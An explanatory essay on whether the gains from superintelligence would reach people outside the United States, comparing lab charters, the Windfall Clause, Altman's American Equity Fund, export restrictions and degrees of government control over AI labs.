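# Would superintelligence be shared with the rest of the world, and would governments nationalise the labs that build it?

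## What sharing superintelligence and nationalising a lab would mean

Superintelligence usually means artificial intelligence (AI) that is much more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built it. Several companies say they intend to and that all of humanity will gain from it, but most of them are based in the United States. Would people elsewhere receive a share of what such a system produces, or a say in what it does? And would the companies still be making the decisions, or would a government have taken them over by then?

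About 340 million of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people, or 4.1%, live in the United States. A promise to humanity is therefore almost entirely a promise to people who live elsewhere, and hardly any of them can vote for the government whose laws bind the companies.

Frontier labs are companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People in the field usually place artificial general intelligence, or AGI, before superintelligence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as a hypothetical system at least as good as people at all or almost all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence would exceed that level, but nobody has fixed by how much. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, treats superintelligence as a matter of degree. In November 2026 he asked for limits on how far it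 may exceed people, which could rise as confidence in safety measures grows, according to *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (NDTV Profit, 2026).

A trained model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which encode what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough specialised chips can run and modify the model, which is why *Beyond the Binary* (2026) puts the release of weights at the centre of debates about openness. Most customers never receive a copy. They send requests over the internet to the company's computers, and the company can stop answering at any time. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, are the exception. The eight models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese firm Alibaba that TecAdmin lists in *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) all have closed weights. Labs guard their weights closely. Anthropic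 delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the security around its weights, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

In mid-November 2026, the three strongest models on a widely used composite of tests were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (Artificial Analysis, 2026, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*). Anthropic says that Fable 5.2, starting from an empty folder, spent eight days coordinating more than 1,000 subordinate AI agents and produced an operating system that boots on a laptop (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*). These models still fail fairly often at ordinary office work. The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks of the kind its own staff do, and none met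 the standard it expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). In an earlier round, the leading models had scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). One employer's tasks are a small sample, but the result counts against any claim that AGI is already here.

All three of those models come from American companies. Google DeepMind is a partial exception. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists it under the United Kingdom, where it has its head office, but its parent company is American, so both governments have some power over it. A lab's home state is the country whose law it is under. Chinese firms are the main makers of AI models outside the United States, and some of them publish their models' weights. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight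 model performs about as well on cybersecurity as the top closed models did six to seven months earlier. That gives a rough idea of how far a country would fall back in cybersecurity if it lost access to the closed models.

### Money, access and power

"Sharing" superintelligence could mean sharing money, access or power. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis's summary of research at the Centre for the Governance of AI, makes a similar distinction between the financial proceeds of AI, access to AI systems, and the resources needed to develop them. Money covers profits, taxes on profits, and shares in the companies. Access means use of the models and of whatever they invent. Power covers weights and computing capacity, and also a vote on what the lab builds and who may use it, which is an addition to the paper's list. Weights and chips count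 as power because a country that holds them can keep using them after the giver has changed its mind, and for purposes the giver dislikes.

A new drug shows how these can differ. AI models already do some of the early work of developing drugs. OpenAI says that 35 of 322 proteins designed with GPT-6.2 attached to their targets in the laboratory (Linford, 2026, *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*), though a protein that attaches to its target is still far from being a cure. Anthropic says that its Mythos 5.2 model accurately predicted the structure of 28 out of 34 capsids, the protein shells that carry gene therapies into cells. Suppose that a later American model designs a working gene therapy for sickle-cell disease, which is especially common in Nigeria.

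Nigeria might get only the therapy. Its hospitals could buy doses at a price they can afford and its patients could recover, but the patent, the profits and the tax on those profits would stay in the United States, and no Nigerian would have any influence over which disease the lab took up next. Even Nigeria's access would be partial, because buying a drug doesn't include use of the model that designed it. TecAdmin notes that Anthropic restricts Mythos 5.2 to organisations that pass its verification programmes. A Nigerian institute that failed to qualify could therefore treat sickle-cell patients with the American drug but could not use the model to work on an illness that American firms ignore.

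Or Nigeria might get money without the therapy. An international fund could hold shares in the lab and pay Nigeria a yearly dividend, while the manufacturer sells the therapy only in rich countries, at a price the dividend doesn't cover. In ordinary markets, a country with money can usually buy what it lacks, but only if the seller is willing and the seller's government allows the sale. In June 2026, for example, the US government put export restrictions on Anthropic, which then temporarily closed access to one of its models.

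A country could also be given power over superintelligence but no direct share of its benefits. With the weights and a large enough data centre, Nigerian scientists could design their own treatments for any disease they chose, but Nigeria would receive none of the American company's profits and would still owe a licence fee for the original therapy. A seat on an international board that directs the lab's research would give Nigeria even less, because it could win a vote for sickle-cell research and still wait ten years for a treatment.

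Clare and colleagues describe what recipients and givers would like and dislike about each form of sharing. Money leaves recipients the most freedom but may do little for a country that wants to help develop AI. Access to AI is relatively easy to arrange, but it can make recipients dependent on the supplying state, which may later use that dependence as leverage. Computing capacity and expertise help a country become self-reliant, but they also spread technology with military uses and could slow progress at the frontier by drawing resources away from it.

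They also raise the objection that deliberate sharing may be redundant if markets spread AI anyway. People in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models, hundreds of millions of times in all, and the price of using advanced systems is falling quickly. This is decent evidence about access, but it has almost no bearing on whether people would receive dividends or votes, since a company looking for customers has a reason to sell to Nigerians and no similar reason to give them either. Access is also uneven. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Companies may also keep their most sensitive products off the open market. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI limited its GPT-6 Cyber model to approved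 security customers.

Transfers also differ in how much the giver loses. Once someone has found a cure, it can help Nigerians without any American going untreated. But a dollar paid abroad is a dollar less at home, and each new vote on a board weakens the existing votes. Givers would therefore probably share access most readily and power least readily, though one who fears an arms race might choose differently. A transfer to a country may also never reach its people, because a finance ministry can keep the dividend and a government can reserve the model for its police.

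### From regulation to full ownership

Governments "taking over" AI can mean a similar range of arrangements. The table lists their typical forms, from lightest to heaviest.

| Arrangement | Who owns the lab | Who makes the main decisions | Who gets the profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Private shareholders | The company, within general rules | Shareholders, after tax |
| Control by contract or order | Private shareholders | The company, except where the government has bought or commanded otherwise | Shareholders, after tax |
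| Minority stake | Private shareholders, with a small part for the state | The company, unless the state's shares carry votes or a veto | Shareholders, including the state |
| Contractor-run government project | Private shareholders own the contractors; the state normally owns what they build | The government | Contractors earn fees; the state keeps the rest |
| Full ownership | The state | The government, or managers it appoints | The state |

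Regulation applies to every firm of a given kind and lets each run its own business within the rules. In the United States it has been light so far. During 2026 the federal government relied mainly on voluntary checks of new models before release, according to Inc. Russia. A contract or an order applies to a particular company. A government can set terms for buying a lab's services, and if it has the legal authority, it can forbid a sale. When contracts, orders and rules accumulate and give the state growing control of a lab it does not own, this is usually called soft nationalisation.

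A government that takes a minority stake in a lab becomes an investor. Altman has suggested that leading AI companies give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, writes that the US government already has a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and that the Indian government may take one in the AI company Sarvam AI in return for public support.

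In a contractor-run project, the state decides what it wants, pays for it and owns the result, while the company that builds it stays private, as when a navy buys a submarine from a shipyard. The Project, the government-led effort that the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts, would give the state similar control. In the most extreme form of nationalisation, the state owns the company outright. Ackerman (2026) demands this in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, arguing that oligarchs should not hold what he regards as a weapon of mass destruction. Adam Thierer opposes government control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where he observes that every major technological revolution has brought calls for central control.

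Nationalisation ordinarily means only this last step, in which a state takes ownership of a company or an industry. Kalash uses the word more broadly. He says it begins with equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government purchases and export controls, and that by this definition it "has already begun". The broader definition is useful because a government can gain control of a company without seizing its shares. But it doesn't distinguish a share of a company's profits from power over its decisions. If Washington held 5% of OpenAI, for example, it might still have no say in what the company does.

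A government can have ownership, control or the right to profits without the other two. An export order gives it control over foreign sales without changing who owns the company's shares or past profits. The US government's experiments with taking a cut of the revenue from certain chip exports, which Kalash mentions, give it income without ownership. Non-voting shares provide ownership and income but no control. A government can also own a port without running it or receiving its earnings, as when it leases the port to a private operator for decades.

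Owning a stake in an AI company may make a government more lenient toward it, even if the stake carries no votes. Kalash worries that a government that profits from a company will investigate it less eagerly and hesitate to enforce competition law against it. He therefore wants any public stake to sit in a fund kept separate from the ministries that regulate or buy AI, with its voting rights capped or suspended.

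### Why one question depends on the other

At present, a lab's directors and executives decide whether to share what it builds, subject to their investors and the law of their home country. State control would move some of those decisions to officials, who would act for the citizens of one country rather than for shareholders and customers, many of them abroad. Foreigners would not necessarily do worse, since governments give aid and sign treaties, and a legislature can force a company to share against its investors' wishes. However, 96% of the world's people have no vote in the United States.

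The arrangement determines which decisions change hands. An export control restricts who can use a model and who can obtain its weights, so it could shut out Nigerian scientists while a Nigerian pension fund kept collecting dividends from the model's developer. A non-voting government stake redirects money without changing who can use the model. Full state ownership gives the government the money, the power and control over access.

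How much money each person would get depends on who counts as "the public". A fund that paid out $340 billion a year could give $1,000 to each US resident or about $41 to everyone alive. Plans for spreading the gains often assume the smaller group. Elon Musk has said he will give a share in SpaceX, which now includes his AI business, to "every kid in America", according to Mint's *Safety net cue*. Anthropic has committed 5% of its shares to a "public benefit fund", but that phrase alone doesn't specify which countries' people would benefit.

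There are also options besides control by a company or its home government. Altman recently described three possible futures to his staff, according to reporting by The Information that Inc. Russia relayed. In the first, an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would audit AI systems and track their computing use. This would give other countries some power through oversight, but no money. In the second, the big labs would merge into, or work under, a joint body like the European physics laboratory CERN. That body would supply models to its member states, so access would depend on membership. In the third, a single developer would get so far ahead that it would stop supplying computing capacity to anyone else. Other countries, possibly including the developer's own, would get what it chose to give them.

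## What AI companies have promised to people abroad

In 2017, AI researchers who had met at Asilomar in California published a list of principles, including that AI "should benefit and empower as many people as possible". In *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible* (Conn, 2018), the psychologist Joshua Greene says the point was to tell whoever gets the technology first, before anyone knows who that will be, "It's not yours." The leading labs now describe their aims in similar terms. Someone in Lagos or Dhaka who wanted to rely on those statements would need to know what, if anything, the labs owe them and who could enforce that obligation.

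### OpenAI's Charter and its foundation

OpenAI published the broadest of these commitments, its Charter, in 2018. In it, OpenAI writes that its mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" and that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is the duty of someone who manages another person's affairs, such as a trustee, to put that person's interests first. The beneficiaries clearly include foreigners, but it is much less clear what they are owed. OpenAI commits to using any influence it gains over AGI for the benefit of all and to avoiding uses that "unduly concentrate power", but it doesn't specify a sum, a price or a right of access. If AGI made Americans vastly richer and Nigerians slightly richer, OpenAI could fairly say it had benefited all of humanity.

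The Charter's most specific promise is that OpenAI will stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start assisting it if that project comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI doesn't restrict the promise to American projects, although export controls might stop it from helping a foreign one.

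OpenAI used to promise more. Fortune (2026) found in its yearly filings that in 2016 and 2017 it wanted AI's benefits to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". The Charter leaves out "evenly", which outsiders could have checked against figures. The mission statement in the filings has since become shorter, and Ebrahim notes in *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* that the filing for 2024 also left out "safely".

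When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its original nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which holds 26% of the operating company, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft holds roughly 27%, and employees and other investors hold the remaining 47%. The Foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time. It also has a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion at the time of the reorganisation. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that criticised the reorganisation, put it at close to $200 billion in September 2026. That is a huge endowment for a charity, but if the Foundation sold its whole stake and divided the money equally among everyone alive, each person would get a single payment of about $24.

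The Foundation has no such plan. OpenAI announced an initial $25 billion commitment in *Built to benefit everyone*, which The Decoder describes as a fund for medical research and AI safety. This research could help people everywhere, but OpenAI defines the commitment by field of research rather than by who will be able to afford the results.

State attorneys general, who oversee charities in the United States, may be able to hold OpenAI to these promises. Not For Private Gain reports that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before they let the reorganisation go ahead. The company had to adopt the Charter as the principles for carrying out its mission, and it must publish a yearly report on its progress. When its directors decide matters of safety and security, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

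This protection has two weaknesses for people abroad. In an earlier open letter, Not For Private Gain identified OpenAI's beneficiaries as "the public (including the people of California and Delaware)". The public may include Nigerians, but Californians and Delawareans elect the officials who would have to act on Nigerians' behalf. And the duty to ignore shareholders covers only safety and security, so directors can consider investors' returns when they decide what to charge in Kenya or whether to serve it.

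### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI's operating company is now one too. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance its stated purpose, shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. Only shareholders can sue the directors for failing to do this, and they must together own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, $2 million worth of shares where that is less. A foreign investor with a large enough stake might therefore be able to sue, but people abroad who own no shares could not, even if the company's conduct harmed them.

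Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it described publicly in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company but hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of its directors, and eventually a majority. They could choose directors who care about people in poor countries. But the trust owes those people no money or service, and a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change its terms without the trustees' consent. Like the OpenAI Foundation, the trustees have power over the board, but they have no comparable fortune to give away.

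Google DeepMind's mission, which Dennis, Manning, Clare and colleagues quote in their report on benefit sharing, is to "ensure AI benefits everyone and helps solve the biggest challenges facing humanity". DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary company, and no charity or trust can replace Alphabet's directors for neglecting that mission. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years asking Google for a legal structure like a nonprofit's, but Google had refused. They wanted that structure because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI.

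### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (2020) proposed a way to make such aims contractually binding. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues wrote it at the University of Oxford, with OpenAI among their funders. An AI company would sign a contract to donate part of any enormous profits it made, well before it had any prospect of making them. The amount would depend on the company's yearly profit before tax as a share of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. Using a share prevents growth or inflation from making an ordinary profit count as a windfall.

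The rates are marginal, like income tax rates, so each applies only to the profit within its band. The dollar figures below are based on current world output of roughly $120 trillion a year.

| Yearly profit as a share of world output | In dollars today | Share of the profit in this band that the company donates |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
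| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

Suppose a lab makes a profit of $2.4 trillion, or 2% of world output. It owes nothing on the first $120 billion, 1% of the next $1.08 trillion ($10.8 billion), and 20% of the remaining $1.2 trillion ($240 billion). The total is about $251 billion, or a little over 10% of its profit. Divided equally among everyone alive, that is about $31 each per year. To pay everyone $1,000 a year under the same schedule, one company would need a profit of about $24 trillion, a fifth of world output. O'Keefe and colleagues offer the rates only as an illustration, and a fund could do far more good by concentrating on the poorest people. Still, the rates are modest for a proposal meant to deal with extreme concentrations of wealth.

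OpenAI and Anthropic would owe nothing today. Reuters reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year, and in September Axios put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion. Even with no costs, either company's profit would be well below the $120 billion at which the 1% band starts. Alphabet has already reached that band, with a net profit of about $132 billion in 2025 and a higher profit before tax. It might owe a few hundred million dollars, mostly because of advertising.

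The authors argue that signing would earn a company goodwill, help it recruit idealistic researchers and lower the risk of hostile regulation, all for a small expected cost. To estimate that cost, they imagined a firm in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. If it did, it would owe about $488 billion a year. Discounting those payments at 10% a year and multiplying by 1% gave a present cost of about $650 million, some 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which models the proposal formally, also finds that firms gain from joining in many scenarios.

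The low cost depends on the windfall being unlikely and distant. If the firm instead signs in 2026 and has a 10% chance of earning those profits from 2030, the same calculation puts the cost at about $320 billion, roughly 500 times as much. The labs that most expect to build superintelligence soon therefore have the strongest reason to refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues anticipated this and called the project time-sensitive.

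The legal argument has the same weakness. Directors of a Delaware company must act in its interests, but courts give them wide latitude over donations that seem reasonable at the time. The paper compares the clause to the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax but were an acceptable payment when the company was small. A court might well be less lenient about a promise whose expected cost is already hundreds of billions of dollars.

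Once signed, the clause would be an enforceable contract between the company and a distributor, the body that receives the money and spends it. The distributor could sue for payment but people abroad could not, though the authors suggest that some or all individuals might be allowed to challenge in court how the money is managed. They treat worldwide distribution as the sensible default but leave open whether each country should get an equal share, whether shares should depend on population, and whether poorer countries should get more. They acknowledge that the clause would share money without giving anyone a say over the AI.

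Most criticism concerns evasion. A company might move its profits to a subsidiary, pay them out to shareholders first, or sell its AI to a firm that hasn't signed. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the contract can cover the whole corporate group, that the law forbids paying dividends out of money needed for debts, and that the price of any sale would count as profit. In *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, the AI researcher Jan Leike answers that a company making $11 trillion a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape for one year. That overstates the incentive, because at the illustrative rates and today's world output such a company would owe about $2 trillion. The incentive is still large, though, and O'Keefe and colleagues concede that the company might be powerful enough to bribe or threaten officials. Among other remedies, they suggest giving the distributor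 access to any AI that would help the company in court. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* examines what an English court could order if the company simply failed to pay.

Investors may also prefer companies that haven't signed, leaving the more public-spirited labs short of capital. The authors say the clause may not be worth pursuing if this problem proves unavoidable. To address it, they suggest paying the distributor in non-voting shares and letting the company issue new shares with a prior claim on the windfall. A critical forum comment, *The Windfall Clause will shift investment to competitive non-signatory firms*, considers a similar fix that exempts new shares from the clause. If a company has 80 shares when it signs and then issues 10 more, the most it can owe falls from 50% of its profits to 44.4%. The exemption would reassure investors, but the company could keep issuing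 shares to reduce what it owes. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* raises the worry that the clause would mostly strengthen managers at shareholders' expense and make the race between labs worse.

A government could also override the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a private contract cannot stop a state from taxing the profits. They would let a well-designed global tax replace the clause, but not a badly designed national one, and suggest that an independent body could decide whether a tax qualifies. They also expect that nationalising a company that had committed to sharing its profits would anger the other countries that stood to gain. That anger might not deter a government that believed its security was at stake.

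A government may refuse a company's offer to share its profits, as happened in the Belgian Congo. The mining company Union Minière made so much from uranium there during the development of the atomic bomb that it feared nationalisation. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars, for social welfare in the colony. The governor declined it because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

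No AI company has publicly announced signing a Windfall Clause. The nearest equivalent was a limit that OpenAI adopted in 2019, under which its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in and the nonprofit was entitled to the rest. OpenAI removed the limit when it reorganised in 2025, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake. That stake may be worth more to the Foundation than the old arrangement if OpenAI grows like an ordinary successful company, but the old arrangement would probably have given it far more if OpenAI builds superintelligence and earns trillions. Not For Private Gain pointed out in 2025 that AGI itself would have belonged to the nonprofit under the old structure but would not by default under the proposed one.

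### Sam Altman's American Equity Fund

OpenAI still describes its aims in universal terms. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) looks forward to "widespread flourishing", and about five weeks later OpenAI (2026) listed "universal prosperity" among the principles behind its policy agenda. But Altman's 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, which worked out in detail how to share the gains from AI, proposed paying Americans.

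Altman called his scheme the American Equity Fund. Each year, companies above a certain size would hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and owners of private land would pay 2.5% of its value in cash. Every citizen over 18 would receive a yearly payment of money and shares. Altman estimated that American companies were worth $50 trillion and private land $30 trillion, and he assumed that both would double within a decade. If the tax lowered those values by 15%, they would total $136 trillion, and 2.5% of that is $3.4 trillion a year. Divided among 250 million adults, this comes to about $13,500 each. Divided among the world's 8.2 billion people, it comes to about $415 each.

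Foreigners would help pay for the fund. If a hospital in Nairobi subscribed to an American model, its fees would raise the developer's profits and therefore its share price, and the fund would take 2.5% of that value for American citizens. Altman argued that people who own part of the country's wealth would want the country to do well. The hospital's patients would have no such stake, but they might still gain, since Altman also expected AI to make goods and services much cheaper.

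A national scheme is practical because Congress can tax American companies and pay American citizens, while no world government can do the same for everyone. Other countries could also copy part of it. Altman suggested a test based on how much of a company's revenue comes from America, so that companies couldn't avoid the tax by moving abroad. Kenya could use a similar test to tax what American labs earn there, though it would collect much less and might face American retaliation. Altman's proposal is therefore compatible with OpenAI's mission, but it does little to carry out the part that concerns the 96% of humanity outside America. OpenAI's 2026 proposal for a public wealth fund is also national.

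### What people abroad have received

AI labs have shared some of their most useful work without first promising to. In 2022 DeepMind published the structures its AlphaFold system had predicted for more than 200 million proteins, and researchers in any country can use them for free on the same terms.

The companies have also cut prices. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced a cheaper ChatGPT plan in India at 399 rupees a month, about $4.60, compared with 1,999 rupees for its standard paid plan there. That November it began offering users in India a free year of the cheaper plan. Google offered customers of the Indian phone company Jio 18 months of a paid Gemini plan, which the companies valued at 35,100 rupees, or roughly $400. These offers benefit users, but they also look like ordinary competition for customers. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, note that India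 is OpenAI's second-largest market. They think India's size might let it bargain for better terms, which few poor countries could do.

Africa is a better test of AI companies' generosity because they can make less money there. In January 2026, OpenAI and the Gates Foundation committed $50 million in funding, technology and support to bring AI to 1,000 primary-care clinics and the communities around them by 2028, starting in Rwanda. Even if OpenAI paid for all of it, the $50 million would be 0.2% of the OpenAI Foundation's initial $25 billion commitment.

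Wiaterek and Snoeij expect sharing of this kind to strengthen American and Chinese power more than it helps poorer countries. They point out that countries that provide genetic material for health research often don't get the resulting pandemic products. They also cite space, where most countries still depend on the major powers although the United Nations called for exploration to benefit all humankind. These precedents justify low expectations, but they are weaker evidence about access to software, which costs much less to supply to one more country than a vaccine or a satellite does.

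OpenAI says it can serve humanity only by growing as a business. Before the reorganisation, it argued that making its services available to everyone "currently requires hundreds of billions of dollars" and might eventually take trillions. This argument has some merit, since donors probably wouldn't have paid for the data centres that let OpenAI give away subscriptions in India. Its mission also seems to affect some expensive decisions. Not For Private Gain reports that Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's safety committee, testified in court that the committee had twice formally asked for a model's release to be delayed and had met no resistance.

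Both of OpenAI's reorganisations, in 2019 and 2025, gave investors a larger claim on its profits. Some commitments survived the 2025 reorganisation, in large part because the attorneys general of California and Delaware had the power to object. It seems reasonable to expect the labs to keep sharing things that cost them little, such as research data and cheap subscriptions, but they seem much less likely to keep promises that would cost investors trillions. Valid federal law also overrides state law, so OpenAI's agreements with the two states would not excuse it from a lawful federal order to stop serving a country.

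## Why companies might sell their best systems abroad or keep them at home

Hundreds of millions of Africans have mobile phones because companies wanted to sell them, without anyone first promising to share the technology. The weakness of the labs' promises might not matter much if superintelligence spread the same way, but it would matter a great deal if a lab or its government could gain more by keeping the best systems at home.

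### How trade could spread the gains

Labs already earn a lot abroad. Nearly 80% of consumer use of Anthropic's Claude models came from outside the United States in September 2025, according to company figures in Malay Mail (2025). Foreign customers supplied only about a third of its revenue that year, roughly $1.5 billion, according to a summary of its stock market filing in 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). The two shares differ partly because most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses and less than 20% from subscriptions.

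Anthropic's spending on computing also gives it a reason to sell abroad. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that Anthropic has committed at least $110 billion to Amazon, about $114.5 billion to Google and $44.9 billion to Microsoft for computing over the next seven to ten years. It must pay for much of this capacity even if it goes unused. While Anthropic has spare capacity, an extra customer in Brazil costs it only some electricity and support, so it gains from selling at any price above that. OpenAI sells a cheaper plan in India for the same reason.

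Competition from open-weight models keeps prices down. A German insurer that can run one on rented computers will pay Anthropic only for whatever Claude does better, and that advantage may be small. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average across a broad index of abilities. Mantell and Stewart's more recent figure of six to seven months covers only cybersecurity, so comparing the two estimates doesn't show whether the lag has grown.

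Customers who lose access to American models can switch to these alternatives, as Lo (2026) argued in *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI* about the June 2026 order barring foreigners from two Anthropic models. In Russia, which Anthropic doesn't serve, Chinese models' share of requests rose from 15.4% in May 2026 to 38% in November, according to one firm's figures in Sostav's *90% россиян могли потерять доступ к Claude*. Most of that period came before Anthropic's newest restrictions. The figures are evidence that customers can switch, but they don't show how many did so because of the restrictions.

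Even without such rivals, innovators have usually kept little of the value they created. A factory that finds a way to halve its costs can keep its prices high and earn much more profit if the method stays secret, but if rivals copy it, prices fall and customers gain instead. The economist William Nordhaus therefore compared productivity with prices and profits in American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001, in a 2004 working paper summarised in NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004). He estimated that innovators captured 7% of an innovation's value in the first year as profit beyond the normal return on investment and risk. This extra profit then shrank by an estimated 20% a year as patents expired and competitors caught up.

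Suppose an innovation is worth $100 a year to society indefinitely. The innovator keeps $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second, $4.48 in the third, and so on. At a discount rate of 9% a year, those profits are worth about $26 today, while the whole innovation is worth about $1,211. The innovator's share is 2.2%, which matches Nordhaus's estimate.

The remaining 98% goes mostly to customers, who could include foreigners. But an average across American industry may be a poor guide to superintelligence. NBER notes that drug makers, with well-defined products and strong patents, may keep a large share of the value they create, and a lab with no close rival might too. Investors seem to expect labs to keep a large share. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that the research firm IDC puts AI's total economic impact through 2031 at $22.5 trillion, which Anthropic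 thinks is probably too low. Even Nordhaus's first-year share of 7% would leave only about $1.6 trillion for all labs, chipmakers and cloud companies to divide. Anthropic alone has committed to spend $900.9 billion, mostly on computing, with about half due through 2030.

Investors have previously overestimated how much companies can keep of the value they create. Between 1995 and 2000, the value of American computer, software and telecommunications companies rose by about $6 trillion. Nordhaus calculated that this rise would have been reasonable if the companies could keep 90% of the value they created. His own estimates justified a rise of only $400 billion.

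AI also has to be combined with workers and machines that labs don't own. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson imagines American AI systems teaching workers in Germany to build better robots with existing German machines. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and most of the world's workers and factories are elsewhere. If several American labs competed to sell to German firms, those firms might keep most of the gains. A single lab could charge monopoly prices, but the German government could still tax the factories.

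This argument is stronger for Germany than for Nigeria, which has far fewer factories. Nigeria does have a large workforce, and AI would need people to do physical work for as long as robots were scarce or clumsy. But a country that mainly contributes labour would lose its bargaining power once robots were good enough to replace its workers.

### Reasons to keep the best systems at home

Labs already turn away some foreign customers. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars companies from using Claude, wherever they operate, if they are more than 50% owned by firms based in a country Anthropic doesn't serve. The rule was aimed mainly at Chinese-owned subsidiaries outside China. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) called it the first public move by a major American AI firm to block customers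 because of who owns them, and said it could cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars, a large sum for a company whose revenue for the whole of 2025 was $4.59 billion.

In November 2026, Anthropic clarified its restrictions to explicitly cover the staff of excluded companies wherever they work, according to 72news.ru's *Создатель нейросети Claude запретил доступ компаниям из России* (2026). The article lists Russia, Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Cuba, Venezuela, Afghanistan, Myanmar and Yemen among the unsupported countries. About 1.9 billion people live in those eleven countries, or 23% of humanity. Enforcement is uneven. Some users said they lost their accounts after verifying a Chinese passport, while others kept theirs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). OpenAI announced that from 20 November it would screen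 outside services that give their users direct access to its models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026).

Theft is one reason for these rules. Anyone who can put enough questions to a model can train a rival on its answers, a technique called distillation. Mint reports that 5% to 7% of Anthropic's 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, probably including other labs distilling its models. On revenue of $33 billion in the first nine months of the year, that would be about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. A lab that sells its best model earns money now but may help a competitor catch up. Customers could also misuse a model to attack computer systems or design a virus. Neither problem requires a ban on all foreigners, because a lab can check its customers individually. Project Glasswing, for example, gives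 selected organisations in several countries access to Anthropic's Mythos model.

Military advantage gives a stronger reason to discriminate by country. Anthropic says that Chinese companies may have to share data or cooperate with intelligence services even if their staff object, and that its own technology could end up helping hostile armed forces. It wants AI to serve "US and allied strategic interests". That is hard to reconcile with its stated purpose of benefiting humanity, unless humanity as a whole would be better off if the United States and its allies stayed ahead, as Anthropic evidently believes. People who cannot use Claude because of where they live, such as a nurse in Myanmar, have no say in this.

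Scarce computing capacity could also limit exports, because a chip being used to serve customers can't also be used to train the next model. But scarcity doesn't necessarily favour Americans. A lab that sells to the highest bidder would serve a bank in Zurich before a school in Ohio, and would probably serve both before a clinic in Malawi.

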